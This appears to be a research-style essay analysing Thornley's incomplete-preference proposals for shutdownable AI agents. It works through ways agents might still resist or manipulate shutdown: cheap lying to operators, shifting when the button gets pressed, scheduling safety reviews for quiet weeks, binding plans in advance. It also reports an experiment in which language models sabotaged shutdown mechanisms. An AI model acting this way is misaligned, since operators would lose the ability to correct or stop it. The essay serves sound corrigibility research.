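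Thornley thinks that a competent agent will not face the choices that could bring this about. To fill the gap between the two trajectories, the agent would first have to choose between them, and would later have to choose between Leave and Block. But (1, shutdown) is only part of what Leave might yield. Thornley calls it a *sublottery* of Leave, meaning a lottery made by keeping some of the original's possible trajectories and scaling up their probabilities until they sum to 1. An agent that could get (1, shutdown) for certain would give (1, 2, shutdown) probability zero. An agent that could choose Leave would give it probability 0.1. So the agent would have to raise a probability from zero between the two choices, which would violate two principles:

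- *Conditionalisation* requires an agent that learns E to set its new probability for H to P(H and E) / P(E). If P(H) was zero, then P(H and E) was also zero, and no evidence can raise the result.
- *Regularity* requires the agent to give probability zero only to logical contradictions. There is nothing contradictory about people leaving the agent running for another timestep, so the agent should have given (1, 2, shutdown) some probability from the start.

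Thornley called this new thinking and said he was not yet confident he had worked it out. When he set out the full proposal, he still listed trammelling as an open issue and granted that an agent facing a wide enough variety of choices would come to behave as if its preferences were complete.

He also suggested there that Timestep Dominance might give the agent a reason to keep its gaps. Changing its preferences would probably use some resources, and a new preference between different lengths would not increase its utility given shutdown at any particular time. If both claims are true, keeping the gaps timestep-dominates filling them. This would partly answer the worry that an agent has no reason to preserve its gaps, but the argument applies only to gaps between different lengths and to changes that use resources.

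### Agents that discover new possibilities

The argument from sublotteries works for an agent that has thought of every possibility. Conditionalisation is a rule for redistributing probability among possibilities the agent has already considered, so it does not cover one the agent has just discovered. Regularity does not help either, because it only forbids assigning zero probability to a possibility, and before the discovery the agent had not assigned the new possibility any probability.

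Suppose an agent has never considered that its operators might change their minds. It believes that leaving the button alone leads to (1, shutdown) and that blocking it leads to (0, 2, shutdown). It has a preferential gap between these outcomes, and it blocks the button. Later it learns that operators sometimes let agents keep running, so the next time it sees the choice as between Leave and Block. Without violating either principle, it has now faced the two choices in the order that Thornley thought a competent agent would not face them.

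The agent still won't block the second time if it follows Global-DSM and Timestep Dominance, because Leave is available and the agent prefers it. Awareness growth defeats the argument from sublotteries, but Thornley's simpler point about existing preferences is enough for this case.

Thornley's training method also puts the two kinds of choice in this order. He explains that developers create the gaps by offering the agent choices between different trajectory lengths in training, and that these gaps affect how it chooses between lotteries once it is in use. In training, a developer runs the agent through a series of episodes in the same environment and reduces its reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. The agent's memory is blank at the start of each episode, so it can vary the length only by choosing at random. The blank memory also leaves it with no record of declined trajectories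 to apply later.

Simple agents can learn the first part of this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who used the method to train agents in *gridworlds*, small simulated grids in which an agent collects coins and can lengthen the game by moving onto a button. The agents chose each available length about equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible within each length. Equal frequencies are good evidence that an agent lacks a preference between lengths, but they don't show whether an agent facing uncertain shutdown would refuse to give up coins for a longer run, a condition that Timestep Dominance adds.

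### How a declined option can require resistance

Thornley's reply to Wentworth concerns whether trammelling can make the agent violate Timestep Dominance. But an agent can also resist shutdown without violating it, if leaving the button alone does not dominate resisting. In an example from Thornley's later paper, the agent can allow shutdown, with the same results as Leave, or resist and get (0, shutdown) with probability 0.1 and (0, 10, shutdown) with probability 0.9. It expects 10 at the second timestep because it would take surviving its resistance as evidence that it is powerful. Resisting gives it less if shutdown comes early and more if it comes late, so neither option dominates.

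The next example, which is not Thornley's, turns this case into a single-souring pump. Suppose the agent can first accept a slightly better version of Leave that gives (1, shutdown) with probability 0.9 and (1, 3, shutdown) with probability 0.1. If it declines, it must choose between Leave and resisting.

| Option | Total utility if shutdown is early | Total utility if shutdown is late | Place in the pump |
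| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better version of Leave | 1 | 4 | A |
| Resist | 0 | 10 | B |
| Leave | 1 | 3 | A− |

The better version of Leave timestep-dominates Leave, but neither version dominates resisting or is dominated by it. If the agent has gaps between resisting and both versions, DSM permits it to accept the better version or to decline it and resist. Once the agent has declined, it must resist, because Leave is worse than the option it declined. An agent that faced the same final choice without having declined anything could leave the button alone.

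An earlier choice can give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. The argument from sublotteries does not rule this out, because all three options give positive probability to both lengths, so the agent can resist without raising any probability from zero. A designer could add a rule for comparing such lotteries to remove the gaps, but that rule might also favour resistance. For example, Neutrality+, Thornley's later proposal, adds up the utilities for the possible lengths. If both lengths count equally, resisting scores 10, the better version of Leave scores 5, and Leave scores 4.

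The example works only because resisting is not timestep-dominated. If some available way of allowing shutdown always timestep-dominated resisting, the agent would not resist, whatever options it had declined earlier.

### Does resistance always cost something?

Thornley originally proposed that the agent always has a better option than resisting shutdown. Resisting takes time, energy or computation that the agent could instead use to pursue its goals. It would then do at least as well whenever shutdown came, and better for at least one possible time. He presented this as a hypothesis and asked for counterexamples. The short version of the proposal relies less on resistance naturally using up resources, because in it Thornley says people can *ensure* that preventing or causing shutdown always uses up at least some.

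One commenter replied with several cases in which resistance might be free or cheap:

- An agent is working on a long-term plan that will bring no benefit until after the first time it might shut down. It can divert some computation to seizing the button without losing anything if shutdown comes early.
- An agent has spare moments in which it has nothing better to do.
- An agent can avoid shutdown by lying to its operators, and making up data costs less than collecting it.
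- The button will stop working unless someone maintains it or defends it from an attacker, and it is cheaper for the agent to let it fail.

These cases affect the comparison differently. The illustrative figures below keep the totals of 1 and 3 for leaving the button alone.

| Type of resistance | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | What Timestep Dominance implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
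| Costs something at once | 0 | 2 | The agent must not resist |
| Costs something only later | 1 | 2 | The agent must not resist |
| Costs nothing | 1 | 3 | Nothing |
| Costs something later but brings a larger gain | 1 | 4 | The agent must resist |
| Costs less than cooperating | 2 | 4 | The agent must resist |

Leaving the button alone is just as good if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late. It therefore still dominates, and a delayed cost alone is not a counterexample. The commenter's planning agent has a reason to interfere only if interfering also brings a benefit that outweighs the cost. He had in mind being able to choose the circumstances in which shutdown happens.

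Spare capacity is a clearer exception. If resistance uses nothing that the agent could put to better use, Timestep Dominance permits the agent to resist, and an agent that settles gaps in its preferences at random will sometimes do so. The case of lying is worse for Thornley, because Timestep Dominance can then require the agent to deceive its operators. The agent would lie because lying takes few resources, not because it wants to stay on, but the operators could still lose the information they need to decide whether to shut it down.

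Whether an agent may let its shutdown button break depends partly on the definition used. Thornley's definition of "shutdownable" doesn't require the agent to repair its button, but Nate Soares and colleagues require repairs as part of *corrigibility*, their broader standard for agents that accept correction.

Even where resistance lowers the agent's utility, the loss may be small. The same commenter doubted that ordinary training could produce the required gaps, because training gives approximate results and the proposal seems to need exact ones. A small calculation supports him. Suppose the trained agent almost satisfies Timestep Dominance but gives a slight bonus, e, to running longer. In Thornley's example, blocking the button raises the probability of the longer trajectory by 0.8, which adds 0.8e to the agent's expected utility. The agent will block the button whenever the loss from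 doing so is smaller than 0.8e. If the loss is 0.001, the agent will block the button for any e above 0.00125.

### Thornley's later answer

In the later paper, Thornley thinks resistance is "almost always" costly in the required sense, where he earlier claimed that it always was. He argues that in the remaining cases, agents will resist only by accident, or openly and at little cost.

Thornley illustrates accidental resistance with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. Moving the factory would mean making fewer paperclips, so Timestep Dominance doesn't require the agent to move it. But the agent has no interest in the button itself and would leave it alone if it were somewhere else. Thornley suggests setting up several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very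 unlikely to block them all by chance.

The agent might also build other agents to help with its work, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley accepts that it is hard to ensure that an agent always prefers to build shutdownable helpers. But he points out that an agent can easily copy itself exactly, and the copies would have the same preferences. Building a capable agent with different preferences would probably take a new round of training, which people could watch for.

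Thornley has several replies to the case in which the agent takes survival as evidence of its power. An agent that allows shutdown and keeps running would also learn that people are willing to let it pursue its goals, which is good news for the agent. Thornley expects agents to be less certain of this than of their own power, so he expects this news to count for more. He adds that both kinds of evidence matter less as the agent becomes surer of its situation, while the drawbacks of resisting remain.

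He also argues that such an agent would put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after almost no effort would be stronger evidence that it is powerful than surviving after a serious effort. In his example, resisting with few resources gives the agent 0 if shutdown comes early and 11 if it comes late, compared with 0 and 10 for resisting with many. The smaller effort dominates the larger one, so the agent chooses it. This raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

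That is reassuring if effective resistance takes a lot of effort, as it would for an agent that had to overpower its operators. It is less reassuring if an easy method also works well. A false report may take almost no effort and still persuade people not to press the button. Thornley similarly argues that the agent will not sacrifice anything to hide what it is doing, so people should be able to notice and shut it down. But lying itself conceals what the agent is doing, and if lying takes less effort than telling the truth, the agent can do it without making any extra sacrifice.

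Developers can give the agent reasons not to resist. Thornley suggests making resistance use up resources, promising to stop trading with agents that resist, and training the agent to dislike resisting. Neither he nor other researchers know how to make such an aversion reliable enough that it alone would keep an agent shutdownable, but he thinks even a weak and patchy one would help, because resisting would then have a slight downside for the agent. In the case of lying, the aversion would have to outweigh everything the agent saves by not gathering the real data. It would also have to extend to lies told only to save effort, which the agent may not recognise as resistance.

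## Changing when shutdown happens without changing its probability

Timestep Dominance stops an agent from giving up utility just to make early shutdown less likely, but not from changing the circumstances in which shutdown happens. In *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Wentworth describes an agent that keeps the overall chance of a button press the same but moves the presses to situations where it loses little by shutting down.

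The case has the same structure as the pizza contract. In B someone presses the button, and in A and A+ nobody does. The agent commits in advance to cause some presses, which turns A into B, and to prevent others, which turns B into A+. With the right probabilities, B stays as likely as before and some of the probability of A moves to A+. The agent prefers this result, but it has interfered with the button to get it.

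### Why the timing of a press matters

A commenter on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* asked why it matters if an agent changes when the button is pressed, as long as the probability of a press stays the same. Another replied that people want a button so that they can choose whether to press it. Causing presses they don't want and preventing presses they do want are both errors, and they don't cancel out just because the overall probability is unchanged. Similarly, a smoke alarm that sounds as often as there are fires is useless if it only sounds on days without one.

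This kind of interference is also hard to notice, because an overseer who counts presses will find the usual number. Before the swap came up, the first commenter had suggested that developers with very good tools for reading an AI's reasoning check whether the AI considered that its action would make a press less likely, and whether it counted this for or against the action. The swap doesn't make a press less likely, so the commenter had to revise this test to cover it.

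### An example with two states

The numbers in this example do not come from Wentworth's post. Two states of the world are equally likely, and the agent doesn't yet know which one it is in.

| State | What people do by default | Value of shutting down | Value of running on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | Press the button | 1 | 10 |
| State 2 | Leave the button alone | 1 | 2 |

By default, the agent keeps running only in state 2, so its expected utility is 2 given a long run and 1 given a short one. Suppose it can swap the states, so that people press the button only in state 2. It then keeps running only in state 1, and its expected utility is 10 given a long run and still 1 given a short one. The chance that people press the button is one half either way. A free swap therefore timestep-dominates leaving the button alone, and Timestep Dominance *requires* the agent to make it.

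If the swap lowers the value by 0.1 whatever happens, the values are 9.9 and 0.9. By swapping, the agent does better given a long run and slightly worse given a short one, so neither option dominates. Timestep Dominance therefore still permits the swap but no longer requires it.

The agent can gain in this way because of how it works out the value of a long run. It averages over the states, using the probability of each state *given* that the run is long:

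EU(long) = P(state 1 | long) × 10 + P(state 2 | long) × 2.

Timestep Dominance makes the agent ignore the probability of a long run, but it doesn't make the agent ignore the two probabilities in this formula. The swap raises the first from 0 to 1. If the agent moves only a fraction x of the presses from state 1 to state 2, the value of a long run is 2 + 8x, so even a slight change in the timing is worth making if the agent gives up nothing to make it.

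### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley's later paper calls the pattern of preferences he wants *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. The paper defines preference by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition makes it easier to train an agent to lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths, since a developer only has to teach it to choose lengths at random.

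Thornley extends the condition to lotteries, because agents in the real world choose between them. The agent may prefer one lottery to another only if both give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. If the lotteries share no lengths, the lack of preference follows from POST and Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, because the agent doesn't prefer any outcome of one lottery to any outcome of the other.

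Lotteries that share only some of their lengths need a separate argument. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the agent prefers more money when the lengths are the same.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| Second | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| Third | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| Fourth | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
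| Fifth | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| Sixth | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option is better than the next in two states, and in the other state their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. The sixth option is better than the first in the same way, so an agent that preferred the better option in each of these pairs would have cyclic preferences. Thornley argues that an agent with any preferences between lotteries of this kind would have these ones, since an option that is probably better and never worse is an ideal candidate for being preferred. He concludes that the agent has no preferences between such lotteries.

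He derives Neutrality, the condition similar to Timestep Dominance, from his principle about paying. He divides each lottery into parts, one for each length, and applies the principle to them. But each part is itself a lottery, which may cover several states of the world. The swap improves the long part by changing which states it covers, and nothing in the derivation counts against that.

### Neutrality+

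Like Timestep Dominance, Neutrality doesn't settle whether an agent should give up utility now to get more later. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can *exploit*, which earns $1 now and nothing later, or *invest*, which earns nothing now and $3 later. A useful agent should invest if early shutdown is very unlikely.

He therefore adds conditions that lead to *Neutrality+*. The agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function represents them. Write uᵢ(Xᵢ) for the expected utility of lottery X given length i. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent must choose X over Y whenever

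Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ).

The sum does not include the probabilities of the lengths. But each expected utility in it is an average over everything that might happen in a run of a given length, so it depends on which states go with which lengths.

Adding utilities across runs of different lengths requires a common scale. A developer can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of a dollar in a short run or nothing in a long one, and the second gives an even chance of nothing in a short run or a dollar in a long one. If the agent is indifferent, a dollar counts equally in both lengths. Random choice between the lotteries isn't enough to show indifference, since the agent might have a preferential gap, where it still lacks a preference after one lottery is slightly improved. The developer therefore also has to train it to take whichever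 lottery is slightly improved.

With equal scales, the rule gives these scores:

| Option | Given a short run | Given a long run | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Swap for free | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Swap at a cost of 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 10.8 |

Neutrality+ therefore requires the agent to invest, but also to pay 0.1 for the swap. The agent would pay any amount less than 4, because the free swap raises the sum by 8 and a cost of k lowers it by 2k.

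Thornley's proof of Neutrality+ shows how this result follows from Neutrality. Applied to the swap at a cost of 0.1, it has four steps:

1. Take a lottery that gives each length an even chance and is worth 0.8 if the run is short and 9.8 if it is long. The swap is better at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the swap.
2. Lower the value of the long run by 0.5 and raise that of the short run by 0.5, which gives 1.3 and 9.3. The common scale makes the agent indifferent to this change.
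3. The new lottery is better at both lengths than leaving the button alone, which is worth 1 and 2. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the new lottery.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers the swap to leaving the button alone.

Changing the scales doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer weights utility in long runs by w and utility in short runs by 1. The agent invests if 2w is greater than 1, so w must be above 0.5. It gives up 0.1 for the swap if 7.9w is greater than 0.1, so w need only be above about 0.013. Any weight that makes the agent invest in Thornley's example therefore also makes it give up 0.1 for the swap. Both options lose a little in a short run and gain more in a long one, and Neutrality+ treats a gain from moving the presses the same as a gain from investing well.

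Thornley describes agents that follow Neutrality+ as behaving like expected utility maximisers that are certain they can't affect the probability of each trajectory length. This comparison holds only for the overall probability. An agent certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown *in each state* would see no point in the swap and wouldn't give up anything for it.

A designer might therefore try to make the agent compare options separately for each combination of state and length. If both lengths are possible in both states, the swap with the 0.1 penalty is worse by 0.1 in all four combinations, so the agent would refuse it. Wentworth suspected that causality mattered, and wanted an agent that doesn't cause switches between pressed and unpressed outcomes even if their frequencies stay the same. Comparing by state would bring the agent closer to this, but the designer would need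 a list of states that the agent can't influence. A swap with no penalty would still be as good as leaving the button alone, so the agent might make it.

Neutrality+ also changes the role of preferential gaps. Under it, an agent ranks all lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths, and Thornley thinks competent agents will always be choosing between such lotteries once deployed. He accepts that their preferences will then be complete over the options they face. The gaps matter during training, because the agent learns through them to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. A deployed agent of this kind has no gaps left for later choices to fill, so trammelling no longer threatens it. It still finds the swap attractive, because the swap follows from its completed ranking.

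### Managing the news

Thornley discusses a related problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues called *managing the news*. The agent arranges in advance to resist shutdown if it gets good news, or to seek shutdown if it gets bad news. In Thornley's example, a coin toss will determine how much money the agent can make. If the news is bad, it will make no more money and will be shut down late, but if the news is good, it could make another $3, though people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good.

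| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Utility given early shutdown | Utility given late shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't interfere | 0.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Build the robot | 0.1 | 2 | 3.33 |

Building the robot is better given late shutdown because more of the late shutdowns follow good news. It is no worse given early shutdown, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The robot makes early shutdown less likely overall, whereas the swap keeps that probability fixed. The agent ignores that probability in both cases, so this difference doesn't affect its choice.

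Thornley accepts that this is a drawback of his conditions but doesn't expect it to cause serious problems in practice. His first reason is that the problem arises only if the agent can bind itself, or something it controls, before it gets the news. After that, resisting has a downside and no longer changes which states go with a long run, so neutrality requires the agent to allow shutdown, whatever the news was. Likewise, in the swap, an agent that already knows it is in state 1 can't improve its prospects given a long run by preventing the press.

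But an agent may not need any special ability to bind itself. An agent that helps to run an organisation might schedule its own safety review for a week in which it has little to do. People will carry out the review when that week comes, so the agent doesn't have to do anything more.

His second reason is that advance arrangements use resources. If the robot costs $1, the utilities fall to 1 and 2.33. Their sum is 3.33, which is less than the 4.5 from leaving things alone, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ won't build the robot. Whether a cost deters the agent depends on the size of the gain. The free robot improves the sum by only about 0.83, so any cost above about 42 cents is enough. In the example with two states, the cost would have to be at least 4. The states in which people most want to press the button may also be the ones in which the agent has most to gain by continuing to run,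 for instance because it has found a profitable way to break the rules.

The third reason is that the agent will use the cheapest method, which is likely to be obvious. Thornley imagines a secret way to build the robot that costs $1 and an open way that costs 50 cents but will almost certainly lead people to shut the agent down at once. The agent ignores the chance of immediate shutdown, so it chooses the open way. This preference for the cheapest method is good protection against the agent building robots or taking on other large projects. It is weaker protection against the agent rescheduling a review, which takes little effort and looks like ordinary work even when done openly.

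Finally, if binding itself takes few resources and is hard to notice, Thornley expects the agent to arrange to shut itself down unless the news is very good. It would then gain little by also resisting shutdown when the news is very good. In a variation on the two states, suppose people press the button 99% of the time in state 1 and 1% of the time in state 2, so a long run is worth 2.08. If the agent ensures that they always press it in state 2, a long run can happen only in state 1 and is worth 10. Preventing presses in state 1 wouldn't raise that value.

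Thornley calls this fairly benign, and people do keep their control in state 1. But the chance of a press has risen from 50% to 99.5%, so the agent hardly ever runs. The agent has also caused its button to be pressed, which a solution to the shutdown problem is supposed to prevent. Unlike Wentworth's agent, it doesn't hold the overall probability of a press fixed, because its preferences give it no reason to.

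### Sticking to a plan to interfere

Managing the news is possible because the agent's preferences before a chance event can differ from its preferences afterwards. Thornley gives an example to show that his agents violate Independence:

| Lottery | Short run | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Utility 1, probability 0.8 | Utility 6, probability 0.2 |
| Y | Utility 1, probability 0.2 | Utility 5, probability 0.8 |
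| Z | Impossible | Utility 1, probability 1 |

The agent prefers X to Y, because X is better given a long run and equally good given a short one. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets Z or a choice between X and Y. Before the toss, planning to choose X gives an expected utility of about 1.83 given a long run, while planning to choose Y gives about 2.78. Y is more likely than X to lead to a good long run, so Z, which is a poor long run, counts for less in the average. The agent therefore prefers the plan to choose Y, but will prefer X if it gets the choice.

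The agent is like a borrower who plans to repay a loan and then prefers to keep the money. The agent's next choice depends on which kind of plan-respecting rule it follows. Thornley relies on resolute choice to answer money pumps, but his first answer to managing the news assumes that the agent usually can't bind itself. An agent that sticks to its plans even against its present preferences doesn't need a robot or other device to bind itself. It can plan the swap before it knows the state and carry out the plan afterwards.

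DSM is safer when interference carries a penalty. Suppose the agent will learn the state and can then reverse what people would otherwise do, at a penalty of 0.1. Short and long runs are both always possible. Before the agent knows the state, Neutrality+ makes it favour a plan to interfere in both states. Once it knows the state, interference makes it worse off by 0.1 in a short run and in a long one. Since the agent then prefers not to interfere, DSM makes it leave the button alone. The Conservative Approach gives the same result, because it lets an agent drop a plan that it prefers not to follow.

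If interference is free, however, DSM has the opposite effect and requires the agent to interfere in whichever state it finds itself. Once the agent knows the state, interfering is exactly as good as not interfering at each length, so an agent that judged the choice afresh could leave the button alone. But at the start, the plan to interfere in both states timestep-dominated every other plan, so it was the only acceptable one, and DSM's memory now rules out departing from it.

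Petersen's theorems assume that an agent values a plan by weighting its continuations by their probabilities. An agent that follows Neutrality+ doesn't do this, so the theorems don't cover its preferences, and DSM can't guarantee that it will carry out the plan it chose at the start. Thornley also acknowledges that his agents might change their preferences to avoid the money pumps that exist for agents that violate Independence, and that an agent that came to prefer Y to X would resist shutdown. He expects such changes to be difficult, to take resources and usually to be easy to notice.

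### Incomplete human preferences and a strict priority for shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also connect incomplete preferences with human control, but the preferences are the human's. In their basic game, a robot learns what a human wants from the human's past choices. It can then act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may approve the action or stop it. If the human is rational, the robot has no reason to avoid supervision. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot will defer only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the human wants.

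Gaps can make a rational human look error-prone. Suppose the human has two utility functions that rank x and y differently, and must choose between x and y. The human weighs the two functions against each other, with weights that vary a little each time, and so may pick x on one occasion and y on another. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, to the robot, these reversals look approximately like random errors. A robot that keeps only one best estimate of the human's utility will then never defer.

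The problem goes away if the human can say that the options are incomparable. Neither acting at once nor doing nothing then dominates deferring to a rational human, whether or not the robot is uncertain. But if the human makes errors, a robot with no uncertainty still always avoids supervision. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by making people pick one of two answers, so the data can't record that the answers are incomparable.

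Benavoli and colleagues' result about shutdown doesn't depend on gaps in preferences. It uses a single utility function for the human and three requirements: the robot never blocks a shutdown the human has asked for, it never causes one the human hasn't asked for, and preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task. Given the third requirement, utility is the sum of a value for shutting down or staying on and a value for the task. They prove that the robot can meet the first two requirements in every case only if the value of shutting down depends on the human's instruction. For example, obeying the instruction could add a fixed bonus larger than any possible difference in the task's value.

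A fixed bonus for obeying may be too small if the robot has many tasks, because the combined gains from disobeying could exceed it. An infinite bonus would make every obedient action equally good, so the robot couldn't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks options first by whether they obey the instruction and uses the task only to break ties. They call this necessary, but their argument assumes no limit on the number of tasks. With a known limit, a large enough finite bonus would be sufficient.

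A robot with this utility would refuse the swap on any terms. The swap keeps the robot running in state 1, where the human asks for shutdown, and shuts it down in state 2, where the human doesn't, so the robot would disobey in both states. The overall frequency of shutdown is irrelevant because the robot judges each outcome by whether the human asked for shutdown in that state.

But in their game, the human has already given the instruction when the robot acts. Suppose the robot could influence the instruction, for example by choosing what to report. It might reassure the human in state 1 and alarm them in state 2. It would then obey in both states while getting the outcomes it wanted, and the lexicographic utility would favour the swap. Benavoli and colleagues also leave open how to build such a utility into a real system. They warn that a robot may not learn it from preference data, particularly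 if the data leave out what the human had asked for.

Part of their motivation is an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave a language model a series of tasks and warned it that it would shut down when it started the next one. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the tasks. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority over other instructions. The experiment measures open resistance to a shutdown that the model knows is coming, so a model could pass it and still arrange in advance for shutdowns to come at convenient times.

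### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley argues that ordinary training tends to produce complete preferences. In the standard setting, the agent can always tell which state its environment is in, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. An agent trained to follow that policy would always choose the same length, which by his definition means it prefers that length. His training method therefore combines the penalty for repeating a length with a blank memory at the start of each episode.

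A small calculation, which is not Thornley's, shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the agent goes through two episodes. It earns 1 in each, whichever length it chooses, but only ½ in the second if it repeats the length from the first. If it chooses the long run with probability p each time, its expected total is

1.5 + p(1 − p).

The total is highest, at 1.75, when p is ½. An agent that always chose the same length would get 1.5. An agent that could remember its first choice would pick the other length the second time and get 2, so it would not need to choose at random.

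In *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Wentworth suggests that a one-dimensional reward presumably can't produce a gap in revealed preferences. The repeat penalty partly gets around this, because the reward is still a single number but depends on earlier choices that the agent can't remember. However, it directly rewards random choice, while Wentworth wants an agent that won't give anything up to change whether people press the button. Thornley needs his further principle about costly shifts to get from random choice to that behavior.

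In their gridworld experiments, Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly agents chose between lengths and how many of the available coins the agents collected. Neither measure shows what an agent would do over a sequence of choices that includes a chance event, so an agent could score well on both and still make the swap.

The repeat penalty might even fail to prevent a simpler version of it. Suppose each of the two episodes begins with a fair coin toss that the agent can see, and the agent always chooses the long run on heads and the short run on tails. It repeats a length half the time, like an agent that chooses at random, so it also earns 1.75. It doesn't need to remember anything, because the coin varies its choices. If long runs gave more reward on heads than on tails, this policy would earn more than choosing at random.

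This agent violates POST because it always chooses one length over the other once it has seen the coin. A developer who looked only at overall frequencies would miss the violation, but could find it by counting the choices after heads and after tails separately. The developer could also apply the repeat penalty separately to each side of the coin. An agent that always chose the longer length after heads would then lose reward for repeating itself.

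Separate counts would not detect an agent that arranges the swap before the toss. To test for that, a developer could build a gridworld where the toss of a coin decides whether the game ends early. Before the toss, the agent could give up some of the coins it collects in the game to switch which side ends it. If the collected coins matched the values in the two-state example, an agent that followed Neutrality+ would give up almost four of them for the swap, while an agent that treated the chance of shutdown in each state as beyond its control would give up none.
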